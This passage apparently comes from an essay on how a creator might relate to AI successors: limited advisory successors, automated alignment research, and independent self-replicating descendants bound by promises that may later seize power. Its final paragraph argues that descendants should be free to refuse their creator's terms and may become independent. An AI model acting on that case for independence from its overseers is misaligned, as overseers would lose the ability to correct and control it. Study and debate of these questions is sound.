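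Making a limited successor, like Gans's research machine, is reasonable when the creator needs one skill and can withhold everything else. A successor that studies the chemistry of old paper and recommends treatments, but never touches the books, can do limited harm if somebody first tries each treatment on a few worthless pages. The arrangement is weaker when the creator can't check the advice, for instance when it asks a limited successor how to keep all later successors loyal. Conitzer argues that if people fully automate alignment research, building the AI that does it is the last alignment work they do themselves. They would have to get that AI right without its help.

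The creator can give up loyalty and make an independent descendant bound by a few promises, such as sending regular reports and never returning armed. This is reasonable when the descendant would be a person with plans of its own, or would live too far away for anyone to control. The agreement lasts only while both sides gain from it and can tell whether the other is keeping it. In Gans's model, the machines trade only because they are too weak to seize anything, so the creator should settle the terms and prepare its own defences before the descendant becomes stronger.

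The descendant also has to be free to refuse the creator's terms. Bradley and Saad doubt that payment can be fair when the worker has no alternative employer and can't access the money, so a creator that offers terms should first give the descendant the means to live without accepting them. The descendant's own offspring won't have agreed to anything, so each generation has to find the bargain worth renewing. Later generations are more likely to renew simple terms, such as an exchange of discoveries, than terms based on gratitude to an ancestor they never met. A creator that couldn't tolerate independent descendants should not launch self-replicating ones, because after enough generations they may become independent anyway, without an agreement.
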